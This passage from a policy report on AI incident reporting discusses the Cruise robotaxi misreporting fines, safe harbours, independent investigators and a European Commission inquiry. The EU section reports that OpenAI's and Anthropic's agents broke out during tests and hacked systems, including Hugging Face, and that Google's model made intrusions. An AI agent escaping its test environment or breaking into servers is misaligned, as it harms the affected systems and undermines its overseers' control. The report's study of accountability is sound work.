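The study is discouraging for anyone in the position of the man with chest pain. It found no responses from large technology companies in cases where another business had deployed their language model. In one hospital case, an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

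### Cruise's incomplete reports

Regulators fined the robotaxi company Cruise for omissions from its reports, which were easier to prove than fault for the crash. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

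Under the US crash reporting order, Cruise had to report within a day and send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left the dragging out of both reports and first reported it in an update on November 3. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on October 3, before filing the first report. But when employees tried to show the video to regulators in meetings, connection problems kept freezing it. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the employees "remained silent" about what the regulators had probably missed.

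The California Public Utilities Commission waited longer for the full video. A Cruise employee told the commission by phone on October 3 that the car had stopped immediately, and Cruise didn't send the full video until October 19. Five days later, Cruise claimed in a blog post to have "proactively shared information" with regulators. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called that claim misleading.

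| Authority | Consequence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars | October 24, 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting | September 2024 |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution | November 2024 |

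The California fine was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum, but the commission's ruling had also cited a law allowing up to $100,000 per offence, with each day a separate offence. The three fines totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the pedestrian, according to SFist (2024). The suspension probably hurt Cruise more. It came 22 days after the crash, and the company then stopped driverless service nationwide.

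None of the fines required proof of why the car's software had failed. The California commission didn't need to show that Cruise meant to mislead it, because leaving out an essential fact was enough to break its rules. A standard this strict could be unfair to a company that files early and doesn't yet know everything. NHTSA made a narrower case that is a better model for AI. The agency asserted that Cruise already knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

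The case also shows the limits of letting a company investigate itself. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which concluded after three months that nobody had intentionally deceived regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a misunderstanding of the rules, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a charge of providing a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation. A company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't prove the law firm wrong. But the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Outsiders had no independent investigation to help them choose between the two, after California's regulators rejected calls for one.

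NHTSA's order did produce useful records. For at least two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its miles driven by postcode, important software updates, known traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise also reviewed its old reports and added missing details to four of them. A regulator needs mileage to calculate crash rates and update records to connect those rates with software changes, so it would make sense to collect both from every company before anyone breaks the rules.

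### Learning and blame

Aviation's case for separating safety reports from liability is that the people who make mistakes often know most about them, and will keep quiet if they could lose their livelihood by speaking up. For this reason, NASA removes pilots' names from their reports, and crash investigators leave it to other bodies to assign blame. In suits for damages, US law also bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash, although they can use the facts its investigators gather.

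GovAI recommends trying something similar for AI through pilot safe harbours. A safe harbour is a legal promise of reduced penalties, or limited use of a report, for those who report promptly and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from participating in a reporting system, while penalising negligent or deliberate misreporting.

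A simple calculation shows how these two measures are related. Suppose reporting a failure costs a company c in penalties and lawsuits, and hiding it costs F if someone finds out, which has probability p. A company that cares only about money will report if

c < pF.

If reporting an incident costs a company $2 million and being caught concealing it costs $10 million, the company will report only if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%. A safe harbour that halves the cost of reporting lowers this threshold to 10%. Doubling the penalty for concealment has the same effect without taking anything away from victims.

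Penalties for concealment work badly, however, when discovery is unlikely. Suppose a near miss in a closed test has a 1% chance of becoming known, and reporting it would cost $2 million. The fine for concealing it would have to exceed $200 million to make reporting worthwhile, and hardly any government would impose such a fine for an event that hurt nobody. A safe harbour is therefore most useful for near misses. It also does the least damage there, since a near miss leaves no victims who need compensation.

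The objections to immunity are much stronger once someone has been hurt. Suppose the triage vendor had known for months that lookups were failing and had done nothing. If prompt reporting brought full immunity, the vendor could file a candid report on the heart attack and escape the consequences of its negligence, and the man would lose his claim for damages.

Aviation doesn't offer a precedent for immunity this broad. NASA's scheme mainly protects individual pilots from licence suspension, and it doesn't cover accidents. An airline still has to compensate passengers. A safe harbour for AI developers would mostly protect companies, which have lawyers and can insure against claims.

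Existing reporting systems differ in what they protect, from whom, and when protection ends. The 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is a useful compromise. It keeps a company's report, and any documents created solely to prepare it, out of court, but doesn't protect the underlying records.

| Design | What it protects | From whom | When protection ends or doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
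| NASA's pilot reports | The pilot's identity; the pilot from a fine or suspension | The FAA | Crimes, accidents, deliberate or recent violations; the waiver also requires a prompt report |
| US air crash investigations | The safety board's conclusions | People suing for damages | The facts were never protected |
| 2022 US cyberattack law | The report and its drafts | Courts, and regulators seeking penalties | The company stays silent and the government has to subpoena the information |
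| Cruise's deferred prosecution | The company, from trial on one charge | Federal prosecutors | Cruise breaks the agreement within three years |
| Full immunity for prompt reporters | The company's conduct | Everyone, including victims | Only if the report is late or false |

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for cooperating, which included publishing its internal investigation, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available. This kind of leniency rewards candour after the authorities have noticed a problem. It does little to encourage companies to report early, because they can't know in advance how much credit they will get.

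A reasonable design for AI would protect the company's own analysis of what went wrong, but not its logs or the facts. Regulators would also waive fines for near misses that a company reported promptly. A company would lose its protection if it knowingly left out something important, destroyed evidence, or ignored earlier warnings of the same fault. In the chest pain case, the man's lawyers couldn't quote the vendor's candid analysis in court, but they could obtain the history of the instructions and the record of the failed lookup, and have an expert run the replays again. This would cost him more than reading the vendor's analysis, so the law should at least entitle him to a plain statement of the facts.

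### Independent investigation

Even a perfectly designed safe harbour relies on the company's own account of an incident. GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which it notes EU rules don't require. It also wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve, because investigators might otherwise have nothing to examine. CSET proposes a permanent agency to investigate significant AI incidents.

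An investigator would first need the power to preserve evidence, including the exact model version and configuration. It would also need to be able to choose which logs to read, interview staff, and run the model to test possible causes. In the triage case, it would need these powers over the hospital and the model's developer too, because the vendor can't compel either to help. It would also need to be able to publish its findings without the company's approval, whereas OpenAI could redact METR and Redwood's report.

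Mandatory investigations would be expensive. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of model access for their investigation at OpenAI. At that price, the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget would have covered 25 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries. Mandatory investigation therefore makes sense only for a few serious cases a year. A levy on all large developers could pay for it, so that investigators would not rely on funding from the company they were investigating.

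Companies also have good reason to worry about exposing secrets. A model's weights are extremely valuable, and a detailed account of how an agent broke into a server could help criminals. But other industries manage similar risks. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research as "security-critical" sectors. Investigators could work on the developer's premises so the weights never leave the building. The regulator, not the company, would decide what to withhold from the published report.

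A shortage of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve. The people who best understand frontier models often work for the companies that build them, or soon join them. For example, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises California on checking developers' claims about risk. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published it, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. An investigation agency could borrow specialists from rival developers, but it would need strict conflict-of-interest rules and probably better pay than most governments offer.

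Technical tools can't fully replace these people. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use. Fifteen build on technology that major providers already run, but Ansari considers them ready only where the company deploying the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. Investigators often deal with companies that would prefer not to cooperate.

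Investigators also face the conflict between learning and blame, because engineers will say less to someone who can fine their employer. The aviation arrangement, in which one body establishes the causes and another imposes penalties, seems best here as well. The investigators would share the facts with the regulator but keep interviews confidential, unless someone had lied or destroyed evidence.

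### The European inquiry

The European Commission is trying to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to account for their agents' hacking without an existing independent investigation to draw on. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It first used them that month to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

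On September 11, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, it became public that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks. It sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

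According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing to open them, possibly in December or January. Publicly, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales, which for a company with $10 billion in sales would be $300 million, about 140 times what Cruise paid in fines.

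The main legal question is whether the AI Act applies at all. Both companies' agents broke out during tests, and the Act exempts research and testing on a model before the model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Commission's powers cover such tests, while Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives the second view some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The exemption also looks harder to claim for models that were already on sale during the tests, as one of OpenAI's two models was.

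The Commission may be able to impose a penalty without winning this argument, because the Act also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. As with Cruise, proving that a company misreported an incident could be easier than proving that it broke the law by causing one.

The inquiry has been slow compared with California's first response to Cruise. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and 138 days later neither company had faced a formal consequence in the EU. California could act in 22 days because driverless cars need a permit, which the state could suspend. The Commission has to build a case first because developers don't need a permit from it to test an agent.

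It also relies heavily on what the companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims. The Act already lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An evaluation here would show whether the companies' explanations are accurate, and might do more for accountability than a fine based on their own accounts.

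### Publication and public trust

OpenAI and Anthropic might reasonably ask what they gained from being open. Both published long accounts of their agents' hacking and now face a possible investigation. Google said nothing publicly about its model's intrusions for nearly two months, and the company doesn't appear in press accounts of the October requests.

This isn't clear evidence that the Commission punishes candour. In August, it didn't say publicly which companies it had contacted, so it may have questioned Google then. Hugging Face had also disclosed its breach before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI might not have been able to stay silent for long. But other companies could conclude that it is safer to say little.

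Readers of published reports can mistake a company that searches carefully for incidents for a more dangerous one. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents in a year. One searches its logs carefully and publishes 16, while the other hardly looks and publishes four. The first appears four times as dangerous as the second, although the two are equally dangerous. Requiring every company to report would reduce this problem only if someone also checked how carefully each had searched.

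Publishing a report makes a system more trustworthy only if the system is also repaired, whether the company acts on its own or customers and regulators force it to. The official statements that Richards and colleagues found gave no details of what would change, so they would have achieved little. A report that includes a tested correction and a measured failure rate gives people a much better reason to rely on the system. Trust may still fall at first as people learn about failures that were happening all along, which is an improvement if they had relied on the system too much.

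Confidential reporting avoids some of the unfairness to candid companies, and it probably brings in more near misses. But it also keeps information from the public. A hospital choosing between two triage assistants couldn't compare their records, and a patient might never learn that software had played a part in their treatment. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the regulator had acted on a report.

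Confidentiality can also prevent the public pressure that leads to new laws. In 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated reportedly AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The police struggled to find evidence, and there was no known developer to hold responsible. Parents organised meetings, and one of the girls lobbied lawmakers in Washington. State legislators then promised new laws, and members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. Richards and colleagues trace these events through press coverage. A confidential report to a regulator would probably not have prompted the parents' meetings, the lobbying or the legislative response.

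A better compromise is to keep the names of people who file reports and the company's own analysis confidential, but publish the basic facts of any incident that harmed someone outside the company, including when the company informed each authority and what it told them. Cruise told the public it had been forthcoming with regulators. People could see that this was misleading because California published its own record of the calls, the meetings and the late video.
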